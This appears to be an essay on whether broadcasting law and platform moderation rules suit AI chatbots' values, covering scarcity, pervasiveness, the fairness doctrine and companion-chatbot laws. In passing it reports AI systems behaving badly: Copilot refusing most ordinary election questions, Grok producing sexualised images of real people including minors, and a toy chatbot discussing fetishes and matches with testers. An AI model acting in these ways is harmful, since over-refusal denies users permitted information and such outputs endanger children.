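# Where analogies with broadcasting and content moderation break down for AI values

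## Broadcasters, platforms and AI models: what each one controls

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions about politics, health, law and morals. Each model tends to recommend some things, refuse others, and treat some questions as open and others as settled. These tendencies are the model's values, and the company that trains the model has the most influence over them.

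Law and policy specialists dispute whether anyone besides AI developers should have a say in their models' values, and under what rules. Many proposals borrow from broadcasting law and the regulation of content moderation, which are both older. Broadcasting law lets governments license radio and television stations and attach conditions to the licence. Content moderation is how social media companies decide what to do with their users' posts, and legislators now regulate that too. Each body of rules developed to suit its medium. A station occupies a frequency that nobody else nearby can use, and a platform publishes what other people have written. A chatbot, by contrast, composes its own answer and usually shows it to one person.

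### One question in three media

Suppose a government proposes to raise income tax. A voter who wants to know whether it should might watch a debate on television, scroll through posts on a social platform or ask a chatbot.

| | Television station | Social platform | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Presenters, guests and scriptwriters | Users | The model, in response to the voter's question |
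| Who selects them | Editors | Ranking and recommendation software, under company rules | Nobody, answer by answer; training and standing instructions shape all answers at once |
| Who sees them | Everyone who tunes in | Followers, and anyone to whom the software shows the post | The voter |
| When anyone can intervene | Editors before transmission, the regulator afterwards | Mostly after posting | Before or during the answer; afterwards only for future answers |

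A station's editor picks the guests, decides how long each may speak and can pull an item before it airs. Every viewer receives the same programme, so a candidate who thinks a debate was slanted can get a recording and point to the part they object to. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission licenses stations and hears complaints after a programme airs, but it has no power under the Communications Act to censor programmes beforehand.

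On the platform, the voter reads arguments written by other users and ordered by the company's software. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI team describes four layers at which a platform can act: the stock of posts, their ranking, recommendations and advertising. On this account, companies intervene more readily when they push a post to people who did not ask for it and when the potential audience is large. A misleading claim about the tax might stay up for the author's friends but be ineligible for recommendation to strangers. Two voters see different feeds, but each post is a separate item that other people can find, report and argue about, and that the company can remove for everyone.

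When a voter asks a chatbot about a proposed tax, nobody at the company reads the answer before the voter does. The model writes each answer on request, and a second voter who asks the same question may get different wording and sometimes a different emphasis. A candidate who opposes the tax sees neither answer. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) contrasts posts, which exist independently and which a company can take down, with generated answers, which a company has to prevent or redirect as they are created. A company that regrets an answer can change only later ones, but it can change them for all its users at once.

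Some products mix these arrangements. Search engines now place AI summaries above their links, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the platform X. If the voter copies a chatbot's answer into a post, the platform's ordinary rules apply to it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that little research exists on how platforms treat such material.

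### The points at which a company can act

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* defines content moderation as deciding whether to publish, remove or flag what users generate. Demoting a post in the ranking also counts. Moderation starts from something a user has made, whereas control over a chatbot is applied at other points, by means that differ a good deal in speed and reach.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers that determine which words it produces for a given input. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts words well across a very large collection of text. Çetin and colleagues point out that ideas common in that text become more likely in the answers, so choosing the sources is already an editorial decision, and one that companies guard closely. No single weight stores a position on income tax, so in practice people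 find out the model's position by asking it many times, in many wordings.

After pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights further in post-training, using example answers, ratings in which people mark the better of several answers to the same prompt, and written principles. Post-training uses much less data than pre-training but acts directly on behaviour, such as whether the model takes a side on the tax, sets out the arguments or declines to answer. Changing behaviour this way requires more training, so it is a slow way to respond to a complaint.

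A system prompt, by contrast, takes little time to change. It is a set of instructions, usually hidden from users, that the developer or a company building a product on the model places before the conversation. The model processes it together with the user's words. When asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation on July 10, 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. The next day, it named low fertility. Çetin and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, attribute the change to new system prompts from xAI. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the reported change of instructions is stronger evidence for this explanation than the answers are.

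An output filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it and can block either. Microsoft added one to its chatbot Copilot for questions about elections in 2024. Researchers at AI Forensics, which published the report by Çetin and colleagues, found that Copilot refused 90% of their English prompts about that year's European Parliament elections and 28% of the German ones. They inferred that the refusals came from outside the model, because the replies used standard wording and the web page's code marked them as disclaimers. Three months later the refusal rate for English prompts had fallen to about 30%, and outsiders learned little about why.

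A behaviour policy is a developer's written account of how its model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public examples. Some companies keep theirs internal. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy, engineering and ethics staff had approved an internal document permitting the company's chatbots to give provocative answers on sex and race, even to minors. A behaviour policy resembles a platform's community standards, but moderators apply those standards to particular posts, whereas a developer uses a behaviour policy to guide training and testing. The model then produces answers that fit the policy more or less well.

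A behaviour policy is easily confused with a usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the model. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin". They compare Meta AI's use policy, at just over three pages, with the roughly 80 pages of community standards for Meta's platforms, and they count just over 1,000 words in OpenAI's guidelines. The comparison would be fairer if it included behaviour policies, since OpenAI's Model Spec is many times longer than its rules for users.

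How much control a company keeps also depends on who holds the weights. In June 2022 Yannick Kilcher, a developer and YouTuber, uploaded a model trained on posts from the far-right message board 4chan to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. Hugging Face blocked the download, and *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) treats the decision to host a model as a form of moderation. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its other means of control, because whoever downloads them can write a new system prompt, leave out the filter and train the model further.

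### Whom the law of free speech binds

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. It binds Congress, federal agencies and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, states and cities, but not companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that running public-access cable channels did not make a private operator a government actor. A voter whose chatbot refuses to discuss the tax therefore has no First Amendment claim against the developer, just as a user has none against a platform that deletes a post. The Amendment becomes relevant when a legislature orders the developer to answer, or to answer in a certain way. The strength of the developer's claim would then depend partly on whether the answers count as its speech, which courts have not settled.

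If a rule applies because of the subject or message of speech, the government must normally show that it serves a compelling interest by narrowly drawn means, and few laws pass this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town's sign code because it set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs. A rule that applies regardless of subject or message, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, faces a milder test. A statute requiring chatbots to give both sides of every tax question would normally face the stricter test because it depends on content. Broadcasting is a partial exception. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Court gave the government more room to regulate stations than other speakers because frequencies are scarce.

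Other legal systems start from different positions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but expressly allows states to license broadcasters. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services make the provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates. American courts have not yet settled whether providers bear that responsibility.

### Testing a rule by its premise

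Lawmakers or judges usually justify a rule for a medium by citing a fact about that medium. One way to judge whether the rule suits AI is to check whether the same fact holds for AI models. If it does not, the rule may still be sound, but it needs another justification.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI law. Over the past decade, regulators came to favour audits of predictive systems, such as software that scores applicants for jobs or loans. An auditor runs the software on past cases with recorded outcomes and counts the errors. This works because the software has one task and each case has a right answer. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task, and its score on a set of test questions is weak evidence of how it will perform in a given use, so regulators learn much less from auditing it.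 The paper concludes that regulation should target particular uses and their effects and rely sparingly on technical properties of the model.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove posts. That duty applies when a company has suppressed something a user wrote, which a chatbot does not do when it declines to discuss a tax. Yet a voter who asks about the tax still has an interest in knowing whether the refusal came from a legal duty, a company policy or a faulty filter. Carozza and Nossel propose something close to this: users should be able to object to answers they believe are false or harmful, receive a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human being. A duty to explain could therefore extend to chatbots, but it would protect the reader rather than the author.

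### How far generative AI continues from social media

Several scholars have compared generative AI directly with social media. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) argues that the debates and evidence on regulating social media can inform the regulation of generative AI, and compares what the two technologies let people do, noting both similarities and differences. AI companies, for example, now face accusations of political bias that resemble those against social media companies. *Position* (Appel, 2025), the version published at a machine learning conference, makes four recommendations based on the platforms' history: counter bias and the perception of bias, for instance through transparency and oversight boards; address specific worries such as young people's wellbeing and election integrity; promote computational social science; and take a more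 global perspective. These recommendations apply whether a user or a model wrote the words, which helps to explain why they transfer so easily.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2024) puts search engines, social networks and chatbots into one class, "digital media platforms". They all use algorithms to filter, recommend or generate content, they depend on large stocks of data, and a few global companies control them. They have also taken over the gatekeeping that newspapers and broadcasters used to do. Abiri calls generative AI an evolution, not a revolution, and argues that it sustains or worsens problems that platforms had already caused. One is the "bypass effect", in which global companies go around the local editors and public intellectuals who once set the limits of acceptable speech in their communities. The other is the echo chamber, which Abiri expects to narrow as chatbots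 adapt to individual users. Because the problems are shared, Abiri argues that regulation should have the same aim for all these platforms, which is media institutions that deserve and enjoy public trust.

Abiri's argument about power over public debate is persuasive, but some of the support for it is weaker. Abiri writes that social media at least have community standards written by people, while generative AI's algorithms create content independently. But people also write behaviour policies and rate answers in post-training, so chatbots are closer to platforms than Abiri allows. Abiri also says that most major generative AI companies already dominate search or social media. That fits Google, Meta and Microsoft, but OpenAI and Anthropic came from outside those markets. Çetin and colleagues report that a 2025 ruling on Google's search monopoly cited generative AI as emerging competition.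 They add that AI companies still depend on the indexes of the search engines they are trying to displace, so the newcomers may not reduce concentration much.

In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Napoli and Adi (2025) draw lessons from the history of social media governance. They say its missteps included treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on self-regulation and not having a dedicated regulator, and they think the stakes may be higher with generative AI. Their argument is about how governments behave when a new industry grows quickly, so it doesn't depend on any similarity between a chatbot's answer and a social media post.

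Some argue that the analogy with platforms breaks down because AI models generate content themselves. Platform regulation assumes that companies host, search and recommend material that users supply. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this assumption failed when Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Deleting the images and punishing the users who requested them leaves in place the feature that makes more, so the article calls for regulators to act on the model's capabilities. According to Carozza and Nossel, Section 230, the American statute that generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, will probably not protect chatbot companies in the same way.

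Drawing on industry experience, Forum AI also argues that the stock of posts, the ranking and the recommendations all merge into the model, and the question changes from whether a post should stay up to what the model should say. This is true of most answers, but Microsoft's block on election queries was still a yes-or-no decision, like whether to remove a post. The Grok images are also an easier case than the tax question. Just Security acknowledges that regulators could move fast where everyone already agreed that the material was harmful, but people don't agree on whether it is harmful for a chatbot to lean slightly for or against a tax rise.

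The disagreement has practical consequences in Europe, which has one law for platforms and another for AI. Abiri considers the Digital Services Act the better instrument for the media side of generative AI, because it addresses online media while the AI Act concentrates on measurable risk. Çetin and colleagues find gaps in both. The Digital Services Act was designed around users' content and harms that arise while a service is running, while the AI Act treats a system as a product to check before it reaches the market. They propose combining the two, so that a chatbot used as a source of information would face checks before release and oversight afterwards, whether it is a separate product or part of a search engine.

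## Scarcity and pervasiveness as reasons to regulate a medium

American courts let the government regulate broadcasters more closely than newspapers for two main reasons. The first, called the scarcity rationale, is that broadcast frequencies are in short supply. The second, the pervasiveness rationale, is that radio and television enter the home uninvited, and children can hear or watch them without an adult's help. Neither argument clearly extends to chatbots.

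### From interference to licences

The Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) gives the standard account of how radio came under federal control. By November 1925 almost 600 American stations were sharing 96 channels, and 175 more applicants were waiting. The Secretary of Commerce issued licences, but a court had held that he could not refuse one because of interference. In 1926 another court held that he could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours, and he stopped trying to. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Court wrote. Congress then passed the Radio Act of 1927, the model for the Communications Act of 1934.

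The scarcity rationale builds on this history in five steps:

1. Stations that use the same frequency in the same area drown each other out.
2. The spectrum has room for fewer stations than there are people who want to run one.
3. The government must therefore turn some applicants away.
4. Several applicants may be equally competent technically, so the government needs some other standard for choosing among them. Congress chose the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".
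5. A licensee holds a temporary privilege that the government has denied to others, so the government may require the licensee to serve those others and the audience.

The Supreme Court relied on the first four steps in 1943, when radio networks challenged federal limits on their contracts with stations. The networks argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could only keep stations' signals from interfering with each other. The Court answered that Congress had also told the FCC to decide who could broadcast. Preventing interference alone would not stop one owner from getting both licences in a town with room for two stations and broadcasting the same programmes on each. The Court also noted a limit that matters for AI. Congress had not let the FCC choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, and if Congress had, the Court said, the case would have been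 "wholly different".

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld an FCC order requiring a Pennsylvania station to give the writer Fred Cook time to reply to an attack it had broadcast on him. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and only 10 frequencies exist, the 10 who get them have no better constitutional claim than the 90 who don't. It concluded that the government may make a licensee share the frequency, and that the rights of viewers and listeners come before the broadcaster's.

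The broadcasters argued that frequencies were no longer scarce, and they had some evidence. In the 100 largest markets, 84 of the 297 channels in the newer UHF television band were still free, although licensees and applicants had taken all 264 commercial channels in the older VHF band. The Court upheld the reply rules anyway. It reasoned that existing stations had network ties, experience and established audience habits, partly because the government had chosen them over competitors early on. On this argument the rules can outlast the shortage, but only because the government helped create the stations' advantage.

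### Newspapers, and the objection that everything is scarce

Five years later, in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that imposed a very similar duty on newspapers. The 1913 law let candidates demand free space to reply when a newspaper attacked their character or record, and the reply had to be as conspicuous as the attack. The case arose after the *Miami Herald* refused to print replies from Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature.

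Tornillo's side argued that control of newspapers had become too concentrated. Starting a newspaper had been cheap in 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, but by the 1970s it was close to impossible in most cities. Groups and chains owned nearly half of American dailies, and only 4% of large cities still had effective competition between papers. Syndicated columns made opinion on national questions more uniform. The Court described this argument at length and did not dispute it. But it held that the law was unconstitutional however valid the complaint, because it took space and money from the newspaper, would push editors to avoid controversy and, even if it cost nothing, intruded on editors' choice of what to print.

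*Red Lion* and *Tornillo* are hard to reconcile. In *Red Lion* the Court said the danger that stations would avoid controversial subjects was speculative, but in *Tornillo* it treated the same danger for newspapers as a reason to strike the law down. The *Tornillo* opinion does not mention *Red Lion*. The difference is that broadcasters need a licence because their signals can interfere with one another, whereas newspapers don't interfere with one another and need no government permission to print.

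Economists and judges have disputed that this difference justifies control of content. Ronald Coase, in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), pointed out that nearly every resource is scarce, in that people want more of it than exists. Land is scarce, and societies allocate it through property rights and prices. Judge Robert Bork made a similar point in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1986), observing that newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too.

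Defenders of regulation can answer that a shortage of trucks never made a newspaper unreadable, whereas interference from too many transmitters did make radio unlistenable. Interference is a good reason to grant exclusive rights to frequencies. It is a weaker reason to choose licensees by what they plan to broadcast, because the government could sell the rights to the highest bidder, as it has done with many spectrum licences since 1994.

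Some defenders rely less on scarcity. Magarian, in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* (2008), describes the view that the airwaves belong to the public and that licensees hold them as trustees. He also describes the law professor Jerome Barron's theory that private owners of mass media can suppress ideas as effectively as governments do, so the First Amendment permits and even requires rights of access. Barron's theory does not depend on the physics of radio, so it would also apply to AI developers. But the Court rejected it in *Tornillo*, and Magarian writes that courts since then have mostly protected whatever distribution of opportunities to speak the market produces.

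### Why the argument stopped at broadcasting

Cable television brought many more channels. *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994) concerned a federal law that made cable companies set aside some channels for local broadcast stations. The government wanted the Supreme Court to apply the lenient test from *Red Lion*, but the Court refused because cable has neither a shortage of spectrum nor interference between signals. It added that merely asserting a market failure is not enough to lower the constitutional standard.

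But the cable companies did not win outright. The Court found the rule content-neutral because it favoured stations for how they transmitted, not what they said, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. It also noted that a cable company's wire into the home gives the company control over most of the programming subscribers receive, whereas a newspaper can't stop its readers from buying another paper. After further fact-finding, the Court upheld the rule in 1997.

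That same year, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Court wrote that the internet could hardly be considered a scarce commodity for expression, since it offered almost unlimited capacity for communication at low cost.

*Red Lion* still binds lower courts in broadcasting cases. In The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting Broadcast Fairness* (2025), Richard Pierce argues that the Supreme Court should overturn it, Daniel Suhr argues for keeping it, and Randolph May argues that either the Court should overturn it or Congress should remove the FCC's broad power to require fairness. The Court has declined to extend *Red Lion* to cable or the internet, and applying it to chatbots would also require extending it.

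### Is anything scarce in AI?

Running a chatbot doesn't require a broadcast frequency, but some inputs and positions in the AI industry are hard to get. Computing power is the one that most resembles spectrum. A chip working on one company's model cannot work on another's at the same time, and the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027, a sum few organisations can pay.

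Chips lack the properties that made radio licences necessary. Two models running in neighbouring data centres do not interfere with each other's answers. Manufacturers can make more chips, though slowly, and developers mostly get them by paying rather than by applying to a regulator. Compute is scarce in the ordinary economic sense, as Bork said newsprint was.

The small number of leading developers better matches the worry behind the scarcity rationale, that a few owners would decide what the public hears. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app for the end of 2025. The measures differ, so they don't give market shares, but few broadcasters have ever had audiences of that size. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*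 (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on access to language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranked first, so the order of the three deserves more caution than the total.

The same estimates show that these positions are unsettled. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023 and 27% in 2025, while Google's rose from 7% to 21%. In 1969, by contrast, a competitor could not take over a radio licence holder's frequency by offering a better programme.

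People who dislike the leading models' values can also build on a model that someone else has trained. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published a version of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. An applicant whom the FCC turned away had no comparable way to get on the air. But a downloadable model only lets a dissenting group speak and doesn't bring it an audience, and running a large one still takes expensive hardware.

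This leaves market concentration, a real problem that broadcasting law does not solve. Lawyers for access made a strong case about concentration in *Tornillo* and lost, and in *Turner* the Court refused to treat an alleged market failure as equivalent to a shortage of frequencies. A footnote in *Red Lion* left open whether economic scarcity, where a market can support only so many stations, could justify regulation on its own. That kind of scarcity is closer to the position of AI developers than interference is. But the Court has not since accepted it as sufficient, and *Tornillo* suggests that it would not be for media that need no licence.

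Default placement can influence which AI people use, even when there are many developers. A company that controls a phone's operating system can decide which assistant opens when the user holds down a button, and a search engine can put its own AI summary above every link. In September 2025, the judge in the search monopoly case against Google barred the company from exclusive distribution contracts covering its search engine and its Gemini app, but still allowed it to pay for placement. The nearest precedent is cable companies' control of the wire into the home, which mattered in *Turner*. The comparison is imperfect because a phone owner can install a rival chatbot in a minute, while a cable subscriber could not install a rival cable.

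Where such control exists, *Turner* supports rules about access, such as requiring a phone company to let users pick another assistant. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has such rules on default settings, and its text covers virtual assistants. These rules apply to whoever controls the phone or the search page. They don't govern what any model says about abortion or taxes, and *Turner* doesn't support rules that would.

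The difficulty of switching chatbots comes closest to the advantages of incumbency that the Court described in *Red Lion*. People get used to one chatbot, and one that has stored months of a user's projects, health questions and preferences is harder to leave than a radio station. But it takes almost no effort to ask two chatbots the same question. The Court's argument also depended on broadcasters having gained their advantage because a federal agency chose them over other applicants, and OpenAI and Google did not get their users that way.

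A government could create scarcity by licensing frontier AI development and capping the number of licences. It would then exclude some would-be developers, as in radio, and could argue that licence holders owed something to those excluded. That argument would be circular unless the cap had an independent justification, such as interference in the case of radio. A safety licence open to every developer that passes the same tests would exclude nobody for lack of places. A regulator that awarded a limited number of licences according to the values of applicants' models would face the limit that the Court set in 1943.

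Antitrust law remains available even if the scarcity rationale fails. The Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that the First Amendment does not protect private combinations that keep others from publishing, and it later quoted that opinion in *Tornillo*. Ending an exclusive contract can give users more models to choose from, but those models may still have similar values because developers train on similar text and may respond to the same commercial pressures.

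### The uninvited broadcast

Pervasiveness became a reason to regulate broadcasting in American law through *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). At about two o'clock on a weekday afternoon in October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI broadcast George Carlin's comedy monologue on words that nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it in his car with his son complained to the FCC, which found the broadcast indecent but did not fine the station. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four.

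Justice John Paul Stevens gave two reasons for regulating broadcasting. First, it has a "uniquely pervasive presence" in Americans' lives and confronts people in the privacy of the home. Listeners tune in and out, so a warning at the start doesn't protect them, and by the time they turn off something offensive, they have already heard it. Second, broadcasting is uniquely accessible to children, including those too young to read, and a station can't turn them away as a bookshop can.

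The holding was narrow. It depended partly on the time of day and did not decide whether the government could prosecute anyone. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that the First Amendment might well protect the monologue if its political content were the source of offence. Pervasiveness has therefore supported limits on when stations may air indecent material, but it gives little support for controlling a medium's political or moral outlook. Critics still worried that almost any popular medium could count as pervasive. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool warned in 1983 that the reasoning could justify far-reaching censorship.

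Later cases distinguished media by whether the listener has to act to receive the content. In a 1989 case about sexually explicit telephone services, the Court pointed out that a caller has to take steps to hear the message, whereas someone who turns on a radio can be surprised by it. The Court repeated the point in *Reno*, where it also stressed that *Pacifica* had been a narrow decision about a different medium. The casebook chapter *Unprotected Categories* compares library borrowers with radio listeners, who are more likely to come across something unexpected.

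A chatbot that someone opens deliberately to ask a question is on the telephone side of this line. A voter who asks for a neutral explanation of a tax may get a slanted one, but the voter still chose the source, whereas *Pacifica* was about people who encountered a programme without choosing it.

Several products have weakened the premise that people use AI deliberately. Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries in its search results reached two billion people a month, many of whom were probably looking for links. Messaging services have put assistants inside apps that people installed to talk to each other. *Business Insider* reported the same month that Meta was testing chatbots that message users first, although only users who had already talked to them. These features are closer to a radio broadcast that surprises its listener, but the problem is easier to solve because a company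 can offer a setting to turn them off, and a law can require that setting without regulating the content of the answers.

### Children and companion chatbots

The second half of *Pacifica* concerned children, and here chatbots raise harder questions. Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character in relationships that last weeks or months. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025), a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. Toys bring chatbots to younger children. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had discussed sexual fetishes with its testers and told them where to find matches. The maker suspended sales.

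The teddy bear is close to the case Stevens described in *Pacifica*, since it speaks aloud in the home to children who cannot yet read. A companion app is not close to that case when a teenager chooses to open it. Parents of these teenagers worry about the long attachment that follows, which *Pacifica* does not address.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) also limits a state's power to restrict media to protect minors. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state may protect children from harm but has no general power to decide which ideas reach them, and that American law had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. California argued that games differ from books because the player takes part, but Scalia replied that readers had long been able to choose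 how some adventure stories unfolded. He also found the state's psychological studies inadequate because they showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, with effects about as large as those of cartoons, which the law did not restrict.

If courts treat a companion's messages as protected speech, *Brown* makes a broad ban on companions for minors difficult to defend. States could make an argument that California could not, because a video game shows every player much the same material, while a companion responds to what a particular child has just told it, including that the child wants to die. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* on narrower grounds, warned against assuming that a new interactive medium affects children no differently from a book. A state would still need evidence of harm, and so far much of it comes from individual cases and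 surveys, which, like the research on games that Scalia criticized, do not prove causation. The courts may not weigh such evidence soon. In the *Garcia* litigation over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined in 2025 to decide at an early stage whether a companion's output was speech.

Sexual material is easier to regulate. Texas required websites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors to check visitors' ages. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that minors have no constitutional right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental, so the law needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a law burdening adults' access to protected speech because of its content should face strict scrutiny, as in earlier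 cases about online sexual material. A state could probably rely on *Paxton* to require age checks for a chatbot that specialises in sexual role play. The decision is weaker support for regulating a general-purpose chatbot that produces such material only occasionally, and no support for regulating a chatbot because a legislature dislikes its opinions about religion or politics.

In 2025, California and New York passed two of the first laws aimed at AI companions. New York's applies to users of every age. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a session and every three hours in a long one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

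California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a protocol on suicide and a notice that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar conduct. He said the bill might amount to a ban on minors' use of such products.

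The laws that passed mostly require notices, reminders and emergency procedures. In a few places they prescribe a value. A companion chatbot may not encourage suicide, and in California it may not encourage a minor to have sex. Legislators could write those rules because almost nobody defends the opposite, and because they could point to a particular group of users and a particular harm. California's definition of a companion chatbot also departs from the older rationale of scarcity and pervasiveness. It depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many conversations, regardless of whether the user sought out the chatbot or had thousands of others to choose from.

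## Political balance: the fairness doctrine, equal time and chatbots

American broadcasting law has had two rules about political balance, and proposals for AI often treat them as one. The FCC set out the fairness doctrine, which concerned coverage of public issues, in 1949 and dropped it in 1987. Congress wrote the equal-opportunities rule, usually called equal time, into section 315 of the Communications Act. It covers candidates for office and still applies.

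| | Fairness doctrine | Equal opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A controversial issue of public importance | A candidate's appearance, by voice or picture |
| What the station owes | Some coverage of such issues, and a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views | Comparable time and placement for each rival who asks |
| Who speaks for the other side | Anyone the station reasonably chooses | The rival candidate |
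| Where balance counts | Across the station's whole output | In response to one appearance |
| News programmes | Covered | Mostly exempt |

Under the fairness doctrine, a station could air a one-sided documentary on strip mining as long as its other programmes gave the opposing case. It could not ignore such issues, although the FCC enforced that half of the doctrine only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia radio station that had neglected strip mining. The right of reply to a personal attack, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion*, grew out of the doctrine and remained in force after the doctrine ended, until 2000.

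Equal time under section 315 applies only when a candidate "uses" a station, which the FCC's rules define as appearing on it. A host can therefore spend an hour criticising a candidate without the station having to offer anyone time. Only the fairness doctrine covered the station's own commentary. A chatbot assessing a candidate is doing something close to what that host does, so even if Congress extended equal time to AI, the rule would not cover most of what chatbots write about politics.

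### A fairness complaint from start to finish

In 1982 WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile Point 2 nuclear plant a sound investment. The Syracuse Peace Council, a local activist group, thought the station had left out the case against the plant.

A complainant normally went to the station first. If that failed, the complainant wrote to the FCC, naming the station, the issue and the dates, and giving grounds for believing that the station's overall programming had neglected the other side. One slanted programme was not enough, so somebody had to follow the rest of the schedule. FCC staff dismissed most complaints at this stage. If a complaint was specific enough, they asked the station to respond. The station could argue that the subject was not controversial, or point to other programmes that had covered the opposing view. The FCC then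 considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, a standard that gave editors considerable discretion.

The Peace Council won in 1984. The station's owner, Meredith, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and in 1987 a federal appeals court told the FCC to consider the argument. The FCC responded by abandoning the doctrine. The same court upheld that decision in 1989 without ruling on the constitutional question.

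Few complainants got as far as the Peace Council. The FCC received 4,280 formal fairness complaints in the 1973 and 1974 fiscal years and ruled against the station in 19 cases. It very rarely took a licence away. In the best-known case, in 1970, it refused, partly on fairness grounds, to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire.

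### Complaints as a political weapon

A complaint could hurt a station even if the station won. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, successfully defended its editorials supporting a bond issue for a world's fair, but spent about $20,000 on legal fees and 480 hours of staff time. Political operatives understood this. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described how Democrats had organised demands for reply time against right-wing radio programmes in the early 1960s. Bill Ruder, who had served in the Kennedy administration, told him that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" these broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. Friendly reported that the 1964 campaign produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime, and he traced the demand behind *Red Lion* to the same effort.

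Conservatives used the fairness doctrine too. Accuracy in Media, a group that monitored the press for liberal bias, complained to the FCC about a 1972 NBC documentary on abuses in private pension plans. The FCC ruled against NBC, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1974.

The FCC's 1985 report concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was meant to encourage. Broadcasters had described dozens of times when they or others avoided a controversial subject, or turned down an advertisement about one, for fear of having to give the other side free time. But the broadcasters wanted the rule gone, and nobody could count the programmes that stations would otherwise have made.

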